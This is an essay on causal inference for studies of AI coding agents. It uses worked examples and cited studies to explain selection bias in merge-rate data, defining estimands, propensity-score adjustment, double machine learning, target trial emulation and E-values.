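A developer who dislikes an agent's attempt can delete it without opening a pull request. Suppose two agents each try 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The stronger agent produces something worth submitting every time. The weaker agent does so for all the easy tasks but only 20 of the hard ones, and its developers delete the rest. As before, maintainers merge 90% of the easy changes they receive and 50% of the hard ones.

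| | Tasks tried | Submitted | Merged | Merged, as a share of submissions | Merged, as a share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 200 | 200 | 140 | 70% | 70% |
| Weaker agent | 200 | 120 | 100 | 83% | 50% |

GitHub's records would show only the submissions, so the weaker agent would look 13 points better. Submission is a collider, because the agent's skill and the task's difficulty both affect it. As the example shows, an unrepresentative sample can distort associations as well as averages. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn in *Collider scope* that researchers often expect it to distort only averages.

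Datasets can also miss whole projects. Yoshioka and colleagues point out that AIDev excludes repositories that prohibit AI-written pull requests. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI contributions and found that 14.9% forbid AI-written code and 83.3% permit or encourage it. Nearly half require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some projects ask for a note in the commit that credits the AI, while others forbid the note that some agents add automatically. Datasets that depend on such notes will miss more agentic work in projects that forbid them. These policies are probably a bigger problem for future datasets than for AIDev, because 84 of the 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked date from 2026, after AIDev's collection had stopped.

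Researchers also choose which cases to include. Nachuma and Zibran (*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, 2026) calculated merge rates for all 33,596 curated pull requests in AIDev, including those still open. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests with a review or comment from someone other than the creator, in repositories with permissive licences. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, 2026) kept closed pull requests with at least one human comment, in repositories with at least 500 stars.

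| Agent | All curated (Nachuma and Zibran) | Closed and reviewed (Pinna and colleagues) | Closed, with a human comment (Peralta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% | 71.0% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% | 58.7% |

Copilot is almost 11 points behind Devin in the first column and ahead of it in the other two. Part of the reason is that more of Copilot's pull requests were still open, and the first column counts those against it. The second and third columns also depend on comments, so they have the problem described above, where the agent can affect whether a pull request gets a comment and therefore whether it is in the sample. Requiring comments probably removes many of Codex's quick successes, since its pull requests typically reached a decision in under an hour. Each column correctly describes its own set of pull requests, but someone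 choosing between Devin and Copilot would pick Devin based on the first column and Copilot based on the second.

### When expected success decides the treatment

In reverse causation, the supposed outcome affects the supposed cause. A merge can't affect a decision that somebody made before it, but the prospect of a merge can:

agent used ← expected success ← difficulty of the task → merging

Formally, this is confounding by difficulty. It deserves separate attention because developers judge difficulty privately, and their judgement rarely appears in the records.

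Many developers do seem to choose this way. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), experienced developers considered agents suitable for straightforward, repetitive work and less suitable as tasks became more complex. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study that observed developers at work, one participant chose a project-planning task for the AI because it suited the tool, and said he would not trust AI with debugging. But the preference isn't universal. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who would accept more autonomy from AI on demanding tasks but less where they were accountable for the outcome.

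If agents generally get the more promising tasks, comparing their pull requests with people's will make the agents look better than they are. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents still had lower merge rates than people in the same popular repositories. The gap might therefore be larger on identical tasks, unless another bias works in the opposite direction.

Reviews pose a similar problem. Nachuma and Zibran fitted a logistic regression in which having at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging. They suggest that reviewers may choose to review changes that already look viable, in which case the prospect of merging leads to the review. Yet they later write that reviewer engagement "increases merge likelihood" when it produces useful feedback. They base this on a close reading of 60 pull requests, half of them merged. They found an "actionable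 review loop", in which reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent made targeted revisions, in 32 of the 60, and 30 of those 32 were merged. But they describe these loops as converging toward acceptance, so the category is partly defined by the outcome. The sample may also be unusual, because Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and saw no feedback loop and no commits by reviewers in 79.1% of them.

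A repository's experience with an agent can also be either a cause or a result of high acceptance. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the acceptance rate for agents' performance fixes was 51% in repositories that had already merged one to four pull requests from the same agent, and 70% in those that had merged 20 or more. Maintainers may learn how to work with an agent. Or developers may stop using an agent in projects that keep rejecting its work, so that only projects that accept its work more readily would reach 20 merges. Using an agent more would raise acceptance only under the first explanation.

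### What "merged" and "closed" record

Even a fair comparison of merge rates is misleading if merging is a poor measure of success. Peralta and colleagues began with 11,048 closed agentic pull requests, narrowed these to 9,799 with human comments, and inspected 717 by hand. Only 35.7% of the 353 rejections showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer saying the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons: the change duplicated another, had been superseded, had gone inactive or was only a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason, often because somebody had closed the pull request without comment. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which most rejections came from abandonment by reviewers, duplicate pull requests, and failing builds or tests.

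If such mislabelling affected every agent equally, it would mostly blur the differences between them. But it varies a great deal. Clear failures made up 47.8% of the Codex rejections that Peralta and colleagues inspected and 24.2% of the Devin rejections. We can combine these shares with the two agents' overall rejection rates in the same study to estimate how often each reason occurred:

| Share of all the agent's pull requests | Codex | Devin |
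|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 29.0% | 46.4% |
| – with a clear failure by the agent | 13.8% | 11.2% |
| – for workflow reasons | 4.9% | 20.9% |
| – with no visible reason | 10.3% | 14.2% |

Devin's rejection rate is 17 percentage points higher than Codex's, but its rate of clear failure is slightly lower. If we also counted every unexplained rejection as the agent's fault, the totals would still be almost the same, at 24.1% for Codex and 25.5% for Devin. These estimates are rough. They are based on 113 Codex rejections and 153 Devin rejections, and some workflow problems, such as duplicating existing work, may be partly the agent's fault. Still, most of the gap in rejection rates seems to come from how people used Devin and managed its pull requests, so the gap is weak evidence that Codex writes better code.

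A merge can also overstate what an agent did on its own. Peralta and colleagues found that in 15.4% of the merged pull requests they read, reviewers had either given feedback that the agent acted on or added commits of their own. This was true of 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests and only 1 of Codex's 167. Copilot's merged pull requests were thus often joint work with a person, while Codex's were usually accepted unchanged.

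The date when data collection ends can also introduce error. Russo reports that the last merge or closure in AIDev's curated data came less than four hours after the newest pull request was created. Pull requests from the final days therefore had little time to be merged, and some studies counted those still open as unmerged. Counting the 6.9% that were still open this way lowers the measured merge rate most for agents whose work waits longest for a decision.

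### Why one regression cannot give every effect

Even when an analyst has dealt with all these problems for one question, such as the effect of the agent on merging, it is a mistake to assume that the regression's other coefficients are also effects. Westreich and Greenland (2013) named this mistake *The Table 2 Fallacy* because the second table of an epidemiology paper often lists all the coefficients from one model.

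Their example concerns the effect of HIV infection on the risk of stroke. Smoking and age may affect both, so the analyst adjusts for them:

smoking → HIV → stroke, and smoking → stroke

age → smoking, HIV and stroke

If this diagram is complete and the model has the right form, the coefficient for HIV describes its total effect on the odds of stroke at a given age and level of smoking. The coefficient for smoking describes only its direct effect, because the model holds HIV fixed and so excludes any harm that smoking does by making infection more likely. The coefficient for age likewise excludes any effect that works through smoking or HIV.

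The problem is worse if something unmeasured affects both smoking and stroke. The coefficient for HIV is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the only route from the unmeasured variable to HIV. But the coefficient for smoking is now confounded, and so is the coefficient for age, because smoking is a collider between age and the unmeasured variable. Nothing in the regression output shows that only the HIV coefficient is correct.

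Suppose each extra 100 lines of code in a pull request lowers its chance of merging by 2 percentage points directly and also attracts two more reviewer comments, each of which lowers it by a further 1.5 points. The total effect is −5 points, but in a linear regression that includes both size and comments, with no confounding, the coefficient for size is only −2. Yoshioka and colleagues put size in the same model as 26 features of reviews and discussion, and then encouraged maintainers to give agents smaller tasks so that the results would be easier to review. Their coefficients for size leave out much of that benefit because the model holds the reviewing fixed.

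The effect of size and the effect of the agent need different models, so adding or removing a variable can't make one model work for both. An analyst who wants the total effect of size should leave out the comments and include whatever leads developers to attempt large changes, such as their familiarity with the project. An analyst who wants the effect of the agent should include the planned size of the task, if developers choose agents with that in mind. DAGitty's guide *The Table 2 Fallacy* concludes that we can usually read at most one coefficient in a regression as a total causal effect. Westreich and Greenland recommend reporting only the main estimate and listing the adjustment variables in a footnote, or fitting a separate model for each effect and saying whether it is total or direct.

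## Stating the causal question: which change, for whom, on what outcome

Each effect needs its own model, so an analyst has to choose which effect to estimate before deciding what to adjust for. The question "Does AI help developers?" is too vague to identify one effect. Someone asking it may want to know whether to buy licences or whether to open the tool, and may be thinking of one bug fix or a year's work. The correct answers to these more specific questions can differ a great deal.

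In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that a study is designed to estimate. To define a causal estimand, researchers specify the two conditions to compare, the people or tasks they apply to, the outcome, and the period over which to measure it.

### How the answer changes with the question

Imagine a company with 100 developers and no AI tools. If it bought everyone a coding agent, 40 would use it and finish two more tasks a month on average. The other 60 would ignore it, although they would gain half a task each if they used it. If the company only permitted agents and left developers to pay, only the ten most eager would use one, and they would gain three tasks each. An older assistant, which completes lines of code as developers type, would by itself give the 40 users 1.5 of their two extra tasks.

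| Change | Averaged over | Extra tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting agents, compared with banning them | all 100 developers | 0.3 |
| Giving everyone access, compared with no AI | all 100 developers | 0.8 |
| Giving everyone access, compared with the older assistant | all 100 developers | 0.2 |
| Everyone using the agent, compared with no AI | all 100 developers | 1.1 |
| Using the agent, compared with no AI | the 40 who would choose to | 2.0 |

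A manager deciding whether to buy licences needs to know the effect of access, which accounts for unused licences, while a developer deciding whether to open the tool needs to know the effect of using it. Medical researchers make the same distinction. *Using the target trial framework for combining information* (2026) separates the effect of being assigned a strategy for preventing blood clots from the effect of being assigned it and following it.

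The comparison seems to matter in real projects too. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) estimated the effect of adopting a coding agent, however much the project then used it. Monthly commits rose by 36.3% in projects with no visible earlier AI tool, but by only 3.1% in projects that already used AI assistants inside their code editors. Given its standard error, the second estimate is compatible with anything from about a 14% fall to a 23% rise. Projects with earlier AI tools were also more popular and busier, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

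The period and the outcome matter as well. In the projects with earlier AI tools, commits rose for about three months, but the estimate for six months after adoption was a fall of about 35%. Code complexity rose by 35% in the projects new to AI and 43% in the others, so adoption looks worse if the outcome is how easy the code is to maintain. (More commits need not mean more releases, either.)

Even a perfect randomised trial leaves some of these choices open. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, give the example of a trial of a new school curriculum. The researchers might want to know the curriculum's average effect on the students in the trial during that period, or on similar students in general. Effects can vary between occasions as well as between people, and Bynum and colleagues show that two reasonable estimands for the same sample can have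 opposite signs. For example, an agent might have slowed a team down during a trial last spring but still be likely to speed up the same team next year.

### Treatments that are well defined

A question can name all these parts and still define the treatment too vaguely. The notation Y(1) assumes that a unit has one outcome under treatment, however it came to be treated, a condition statisticians call consistency. "A longer description" probably doesn't meet it, because a developer can lengthen a description by explaining the reason for a change, pasting in test results, or padding, which may affect the outcome differently.

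Yoshioka and colleagues measured descriptions partly by length, using the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of characters and the average number of lines. These measures do not distinguish explanation from padding. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) studied pull requests to nf-core, a community that maintains software for analysing scientific data. Pull requests with longer text had lower odds of being merged (an odds ratio of 0.46), but those with checklists had 3.2 times the odds and those that mentioned tests had 1.8 times the odds, even though checklists and mentions of tests also add text.

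*What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) looked at the issues, or task descriptions, that developers give to GitHub Copilot. In its model, a longer issue could lower the predicted chance of a merged pull request by 9%, while a longer title, up to 20 words, could raise it from 47% to 60%. These are associations, and an issue is not a pull request description. But they give no reason to expect that extra words have the same effect regardless of where they appear and what they say.

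The causal question must also specify the amount in the alternative. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* points out that smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Likewise, a 200-word description might help compared with a 20-word description but do harm compared with a 100-word one.

Random assignment doesn't make a vague treatment precise. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) warns that the treatment researchers randomly assign may not be exactly the one they have in mind. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of assigning people to an "uncivil" conversation with an AI. The assignment doesn't fix the messages that follow, so the experiment measures the effect of the assigned condition. Attributing that effect to uncivil messages takes further assumptions.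 A trial that told randomly chosen agents to write more would likewise measure the effect of the instruction. If the instruction led agents to reread their code and fix bugs, their code could be merged more often even if no maintainer cared about length.

Choosing a different agent also changes several things at once. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that five agents described their work in distinct styles, which were associated with differences in how reviewers responded and how often they merged the work. Someone choosing between two agents can treat code and description as a package, but isolating the effect of descriptions requires separating them from everything else that differs between the agents.

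### Features that nobody can readily set

Models of merging rank features that people can change right away together with features they can't. A maintainer can start requiring tests immediately, and a developer can assign the next task to a different agent, but nobody can quickly give a contributor ten years' experience or replace one project's culture with another's.

Holland counts something as a cause only if an experiment could, in principle, assign it as a treatment. Otherwise a unit has no second potential outcome to compare with the first. An attribute has only one value for each unit, and changing that value would make the unit a different one. Holland and Donald Rubin summed this up in the motto "no causation without manipulation".

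The words "in principle" cover experiments that would be unethical or far too expensive. Holland still found some cases hard to classify. A student may do well in an exam because she is a woman, because her teacher coached her, or because she studied. He counted being a woman as an attribute and coaching as a cause. Studying is harder to classify because it is voluntary, and forcing or preventing it would change the question. A developer's experience is similarly hard to classify. People do acquire it, but hiring a senior developer is a different treatment from keeping a junior one for five more years.

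The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman applied similar reasoning to obesity. They argued that "the effect of obesity" is ill defined until someone specifies the intervention, because diet, exercise and liposuction could bring someone to the same body mass index with different effects on the risk of death. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that do(obesity = x) means an ideal change that sets obesity and changes nothing else, so the side effects of a diet are attributed to the diet, not to obesity. Similarly, we can ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride even though nobody can change the pressure without changing the tyre's volume, its temperature or the amount of air in it.

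Pearl also argued that such knowledge is useful for policy. If smoking had no effect on cancer, we could conclude without studying cigarette taxes that they would not reduce cancer rates. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* adds that refusing to treat states such as high blood pressure as causes would depart from methods that have served epidemiology well. Defenders of the interventionist view answer that an intervention has to be well defined but need not be humanly feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), replying to their critics, accept that the theory doesn't require feasibility, but say that it leaves unclear what an intervention is.

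Holland's test is more useful for advice, because advice recommends an action and people who follow it also get the side effects. Pearl's ideal effect is still informative because it can rule actions out. If length by itself had no effect on merging, a minimum-length rule could work only in some other way, such as by making authors check their work.

Sometimes a researcher can replace an attribute with something people can change. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes two ways to do this: ask about related factors that can be changed, or vary a signal that reliably tracks the attribute. For experience, an experimenter could show reviewers the same pull request with or without the contributor's record. This would measure how reviewers respond to apparent experience, but not how experience improves code. For culture, a researcher could study separate parts, such as the rules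 for contributions or how quickly maintainers reply. Researchers who study discrimination disagree about whether such parts can stand for the whole. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) contrasts designs that treat race as a bundle of separable elements with the view that race cannot be isolated as a treatment.

### Speed and value

When the outcome is productivity, it matters whether productivity means doing tasks faster or producing more value. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) explains that gains in speed and value differ because people change what they work on once AI makes some tasks quicker.

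Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week. Fixing a bug takes her an hour with or without AI and is worth 10 points to her team. A dashboard is worth 12 points and takes three hours to build without AI, but one hour with it. The team can use at most ten new dashboards a week. Without AI, building dashboards earns 4 points an hour, so she spends the whole week on bugs. With AI it earns 12, so she builds all ten and fixes 30 bugs in the remaining time.

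| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 40 | 30 |
| Dashboards built | 0 | 10 |
| Hours worked | 40 | 40 |
| Value | 400 points | 420 points |

Her AI-assisted tasks go three times faster, but her week is worth only 5% more. Each dashboard adds just 2 points because it replaces a bug fix worth almost as much. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick. If AI had instead tripled the speed of fixing bugs, and there were enough bugs to fix, the value of her week would have tripled. We can't tell from the speed-up alone which of these happened.

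METR therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift, or gain from AI. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI would make the work she did before, which in this example is no faster at all. Uplift on new tasks compares the time her new week would have taken without AI, 60 hours, with the 40 hours it took, a gain of 50%. Uplift in value is 5%. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that under certain conditions:

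uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

We assume that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks, know how long each takes, and get twice the value from doing twice as much of everything. If AI halves the time the old tasks take, people could do twice as many, so whatever they choose must be worth at least twice as much as before. If the new tasks would have taken three times as long without AI, people could have done a third of each without it, for a third of the value. They preferred their old tasks, so those were worth at least that much, and value has at most tripled.

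The limits can be far apart. In one of METR's examples, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one but doesn't speed up writing documents. The uplift is 67% on old tasks and 200% on new tasks, while the uplift in value is 124%. The ranking can also fail if people misjudge where AI helps or run out of valuable work. In the second case, value may rise by even less than the lower limit.

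METR raises a similar problem with an economy-wide estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who put the productivity gain from the Claude chatbot at about 17%. They found regular use of Claude in categories of task that make up 11% of work, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, or fivefold, which gives a gain of roughly 0.11 × ln 5. But the fivefold saving comes from particular requests, such as translating a paragraph, and METR doubts that it applies to all the other work in the same categories.

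In another note, from February 2026, METR tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. METR divided that estimate by the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. They are rough, because the model's estimates typically differed from people's own by up to a factor of two or three, and were usually higher.

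The note treats these factors as a "soft upper bound" on the true gain, partly because AI changes which tasks people do. One staff member assessed eight pull requests and found that 3.5 were work they would not have done without AI. That work made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. If it was worth nothing, a measured factor of 4 would shrink to about 2.1.

Task selection is a separate problem, because the transcripts leave out work that people did without AI. In METR's example, someone spends four hours coding with a time savings factor of 4 and four hours in meetings that AI does not speed up. The factor for the whole day is (4 × 4 + 4) / 8 = 2.5. If 47% of the coding was worthless, the day's factor would be about 1.6.

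Workers' own estimates show a similar gap. In a 2026 METR survey, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the question. Trials can have the same problem. Some developers in a METR (2026) trial reported choosing different tasks to suit the AI, so differences in time may not represent differences in value.

### Writing the question down

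A causal question should fit a sentence like this:

> For [these cases], how much would [this action], instead of [that action], change [this outcome] within [this period], on average?

"Longer descriptions get agentic pull requests merged" leaves most of the brackets empty. The advice is for people whose descriptions are short, so those are the cases to study. The action should say what the extra words are about. It should also come after the agent has finished the code, since an earlier instruction could change the code as well. A project considering a rule against short descriptions would need a different sentence, because the rule might also affect who contributes. For a developer who uses Codex, the question could be:

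> Some pull requests that Codex writes for open-source projects have descriptions of under 50 words. If the agent were told, after finishing the code, to write about 200 words on the reason for the change and the tests it ran, instead of leaving the short description, how much would that change the share of these pull requests that maintainers merge within 30 days?

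## Estimating effects by adjusting for measured differences

Some Codex pull requests in GitHub's records have long descriptions and others have short ones, but no pull request appears with both. To estimate the effect of a longer description, an analyst can compare pull requests that are alike in other ways, such as the contributor's experience and the size of the change. This is called adjustment, and the properties the analyst holds fixed are called covariates.

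Adjustment gives a causal effect under three conditions. The first is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among pull requests with the same covariates, those with long descriptions and those with short ones would have had the same merge rate if all the descriptions had been short, and likewise if all had been long. The second is overlap, which means that at every value of the covariates, some pull requests have long descriptions and some have short ones. The third is consistency, which means that "a long description" does not cover several things with different effects.

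Analysts can check overlap in the data. It often fails in comparisons of agents within the same repository, because few repositories have pull requests from more than one agent. Imbens and Xu (2024) emphasise in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that analysts cannot use the data to test directly for unmeasured confounding. The argument that there is none has to come from knowledge of how people choose the treatment.

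### Choosing the covariates

Researchers can draw that knowledge as a causal diagram and use it to choose covariates. A backdoor path is any route between the treatment and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. Such a path can make the two vary together even if the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Under Pearl's backdoor criterion, a set of covariates is sufficient if it blocks every backdoor path and contains nothing that the treatment affects. Adjusting for a common cause or an intermediate step on a path blocks that path. A collider, which is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, already blocks the path, and adjusting for it opens the path.

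Suppose there are two backdoor paths from description length to merging:

description length ← contributor's experience → merging

description length ← project's rules ← maintainers' enthusiasm for AI → merging

Adjusting for experience and the project's rules is sufficient, even though nobody has measured enthusiasm, because the second path runs through the rules and adjusting for them blocks it. But if careful developers both write longer descriptions and submit better code, there is a third path, and GitHub doesn't record how careful developers are. There may then be no sufficient set of recorded variables to adjust for.

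Schulte, Fraser and Herbold (2026), in *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction*, preregistered a diagram of this kind. They plan to estimate whether bugs become less likely when tests run a larger share of a project's code. Their confounders include the type of change, its complexity and the developer's experience. They explain why they included each arrow and why they left some out. For example, they assume that experience affects test coverage only through the complexity of the change and the review it receives. Because the diagram is preregistered, readers can challenge these assumptions before there are results.

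### The adjustment formula

If Z is a sufficient set of covariates, the average outcome under treatment t is:

E[Y(t)] = Σ E[Y(t) | Z=z] × P(Z=z)

= Σ E[Y(t) | T=t, Z=z] × P(Z=z)

= Σ E[Y | T=t, Z=z] × P(Z=z)

The sums run over every value z of the covariates, and the cases that share a value form a group. The first line writes the overall average as the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. The second line follows from the absence of unmeasured confounding, because the treated cases in each group then represent the whole group. The third uses consistency to replace the potential outcome with the observed one. Without overlap, some of the averages in the last line would be undefined.

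Here are 1,000 invented pull requests, with experience as the only confounder:

| Contributors | Long description: merged | Short description: merged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established (400) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 86 of 100 (86%) | 4 points |
| Newcomers (600) | 62 of 100 (62%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 12 points |
| All (1,000) | 332 of 400 (83%) | 336 of 600 (56%) | 27 points |

Established contributors make up 40% of the total, so the formula gives:

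all long: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 62 = 73.2%

all short: 0.4 × 86 + 0.6 × 50 = 64.4%

The average effect is 8.8 points. The other 18.2 points of the raw gap arise because established contributors write more of the long descriptions and get more of their work merged regardless of description length. If we only want the effect for pull requests that now have short descriptions, the weights should match that group, which has 100 established contributors and 500 newcomers. The effect is then (100 × 4 + 500 × 12) / 600, or about 10.7 points.

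### Propensity scores

The table has only two groups, but twenty yes-or-no covariates would produce over a million groups, most of them empty. A propensity score reduces the covariates to one number, the probability that a case gets the treatment given its covariates. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if adjusting for all the covariates removes the confounding, adjusting for the propensity score does too. In the table, the score is 0.75 for established contributors and 1/6 for newcomers.

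In propensity-score matching, an analyst pairs each treated case with an untreated case that has a similar score and compares their outcomes. In stratification, the analyst compares treated and untreated cases within bands of similar scores.

Weighting keeps all the cases but counts some more than others. Each case's weight is one divided by the probability of the treatment it received. A newcomer's pull request with a long description therefore has a weight of 6, and an established contributor's has a weight of 1/0.75, or about 1.33. The 62 and 270 merged pull requests in these two groups count as 372 and 360, which add up to 732 out of a weighted total of 1,000, or 73.2%, the same as before.

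Weighting becomes unreliable when overlap is poor. A treated case with a score of 0.01 counts as 100, so a few unusual cases can decide the result. Analysts often drop cases with extreme scores, for example below 0.1 or above 0.9. This makes the estimate more reliable, but it then applies only to the remaining cases.

Imbens and Xu report that methodologists now favour combining the propensity score with a model of the outcome. Some of these combinations are "doubly robust", which means they give the right answer in large samples if either the propensity score model or the outcome model is correct. They still work only if the covariates include all the confounders.

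### Double machine learning

Machine learning can help when there are too many covariates for a simple model, but relying on a single predictive model to estimate an effect is risky. To predict well, these methods often shrink or drop covariates that add little to the prediction. Suppose experience strongly affects description length but only slightly affects merging. A model of merging might drop experience, and the estimated effect of description length would then include part of the effect of experience.

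Double machine learning reduces this problem by predicting both the treatment and the outcome. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, describe the basic version in three steps:

1. Predict the treatment from the covariates.
2. Predict the outcome from the covariates.
3. Subtract each prediction from what happened, and regress the outcome's remainders on the treatment's.

If a pull request had a 70% chance of a long description and got one, its treatment remainder is 0.3. If it had a 60% chance of merging and was merged, its outcome remainder is 0.4. The slope in the third step estimates the effect from the variation that the covariates do not explain. When effects differ between groups, this slope is an average that gives more weight to groups where the treatment is harder to predict. In the table above, it would be about 8.2 points, while the population average is 8.8.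 Gordon and his co-authors used a version that estimates the average effect on the treated instead.

A flexible model can also overfit, meaning that it partly fits the quirks of individual records and leaves misleading remainders. To avoid this, analysts use cross-fitting, in which they split the data into parts and predict each part with models fitted to the others.

The models here have a different purpose from the earlier forecasts of merging. Predicting the treatment nearly perfectly would be a problem, because almost no untreated cases would be comparable to the treated ones.

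### What the study of prompts found

In a study of GPT-3 prompts by Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, the apparent benefit of richer prompts was no longer significant after propensity-score matching on the original code's complexity, length and number of identifiers (names of variables and functions). The study's design makes confounding by those properties very unlikely, even though the loss of significance looks like a sign of it.

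The team took about 2,900 functions from GitHub and put each one into three prompt templates, producing about 8,770 results. In the baseline template, GPT-3 had to complete a function with part of its code removed. The most detailed template added the function's signature (its name and inputs) and a description of what the function should do. Because each function went into every template, simple functions could not be concentrated in one kind of prompt.

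The main outcome was a normalised edit distance, based on how many characters have to change to turn the generated code into the original. Lower is better. The baseline averaged 0.048, and the estimated differences for the richest template were:

| Method | Difference from baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.0083 | not given |
| Stratification | −0.0083 | 0.001 |
| Weighting | −0.0083 | 0.001 |
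| Matching | −0.0098 | 0.29 |

A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no effect. Stratification and weighting left the raw difference unchanged, as we would expect if there was no confounding to remove. Matching gave a slightly larger improvement, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. The results therefore fit a small benefit of about 17% in edit distance better than a correlation that disappears after adjustment.

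The template comparisons also don't isolate the effect of length, because the richest template changed the information and the instructions as well. The third template was longer than the baseline (53 words on average, compared with 39) but produced worse code.

Even a precise estimate of zero would apply only to these templates and to GPT-3, a model several generations old. A current coding agent can read the surrounding project and run tests, so extra context in the prompt might matter less, or it might help the agent use those abilities. The covariates also describe only the code, not the person writing the prompt. This was not a problem here because the researchers wrote the prompts. In records of everyday use, developers who know a project well may both write better prompts and choose tasks that suit the model, so an analyst would have to adjust for their familiarity with the project.

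The team checked its estimates by shuffling the treatment labels, which gave effects near zero in the propensity-score analyses, and by adding a random covariate. Neither check can detect a missing confounder, because shuffling also removes the confounder's link with the treatment, and a random covariate has no such link.

### Writing down the target trial

An analyst can avoid some mistakes by first describing the randomised trial that would answer the question, and then imitating it with existing records. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, proposed this approach, called target trial emulation. For the question about Codex descriptions, the two designs might look like this:

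| | Target trial | Imitation with GitHub records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible cases | Finished Codex changes for open-source projects, with descriptions under 50 words | Codex pull requests that opened with under 50 words, or with about 200 on the reason and tests |
| Treatments | Keep the short description, or have Codex write about 200 words on the reason and tests | The description at the moment of opening |
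| Assignment | Coin flip | Adjustment for experience, task, size of the change and repository |
| Start of follow-up | The coin flip, once the code is finished | The opening of the pull request |
| Outcome | Merged within 30 days | Merged within 30 days |
| Effect | Average difference in the share merged | The same, weighted to resemble pull requests with short descriptions |

The analyst should also leave out pull requests from the last 30 days of data collection, because the records don't cover their full follow-up.

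The start of follow-up needs particular care. Garcia-Albeniz, Hsu and Hernan (2017), in *The value of explicitly emulating a target trial*, call it time zero, and stress that eligibility and treatment assignment should coincide there. Suppose an analyst instead counts a pull request as treated if anyone expands its description at any point. Take 200 pull requests for which description length has no effect. Maintainers reject 50 within an hour, before anyone can edit them. Developers then expand half of the remaining 150, and maintainers merge two-thirds of those 150 either way:

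expanded: 50 of 75 merged (67%)

never expanded: 50 of 125 merged (40%)

The 27-point gap exists only because the quick rejections all count as untreated. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients must survive long enough to start a treatment to be counted as treated. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) count it among the "self-inflicted injuries" of observational research. The bias could be large for Codex, whose pull requests usually get a quick decision. Using each pull request's description as it stood at opening prevents this bias.

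One mismatch in the table remains. The trial would start before the pull request opens, and a developer who dislikes the result might never submit it. If the description affects whether developers submit their work, GitHub's records will miss part of the effect.

Specifying a trial also doesn't supply data on missing confounders. *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research* notes that a database may lack necessary variables and that researchers may not know which ones are missing. For this reason, Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that "emulation" suggests more similarity to a randomised trial than observational data can provide. The criticism is fair but mostly about the name. The method still prevents timing errors that adjusting for experience or task can't fix.

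### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Analysts can't rule out unmeasured confounding, but they can calculate how much of it would explain their result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced a measure of this called the E-value. It starts from the risk ratio (RR), which is the probability of the outcome with the treatment divided by the probability without it. Among newcomers in the invented table, this is 62/50 = 1.24. The E-value is:

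RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.24 + √(1.24 × 0.24) ≈ 1.79

Suppose the hidden confounder is whether a developer is careful, and that being careful is as strongly related to description length as to merging. It could explain the whole association only if careful developers were at least 1.79 times as common among newcomers with long descriptions as among those with short ones, and also had at least 1.79 times the chance of merging that other developers had.

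The formula follows from a limit derived in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015). If a confounder has risk ratios a and b with the treatment and the outcome, it can create an apparent risk ratio of at most ab / (a + b − 1). Setting a and b equal and solving for them gives the E-value. The two ratios can also differ. If careful developers had only 1.3 times the chance of merging that others had, they would have to be 6.2 times as common in the group with long descriptions to explain the association.

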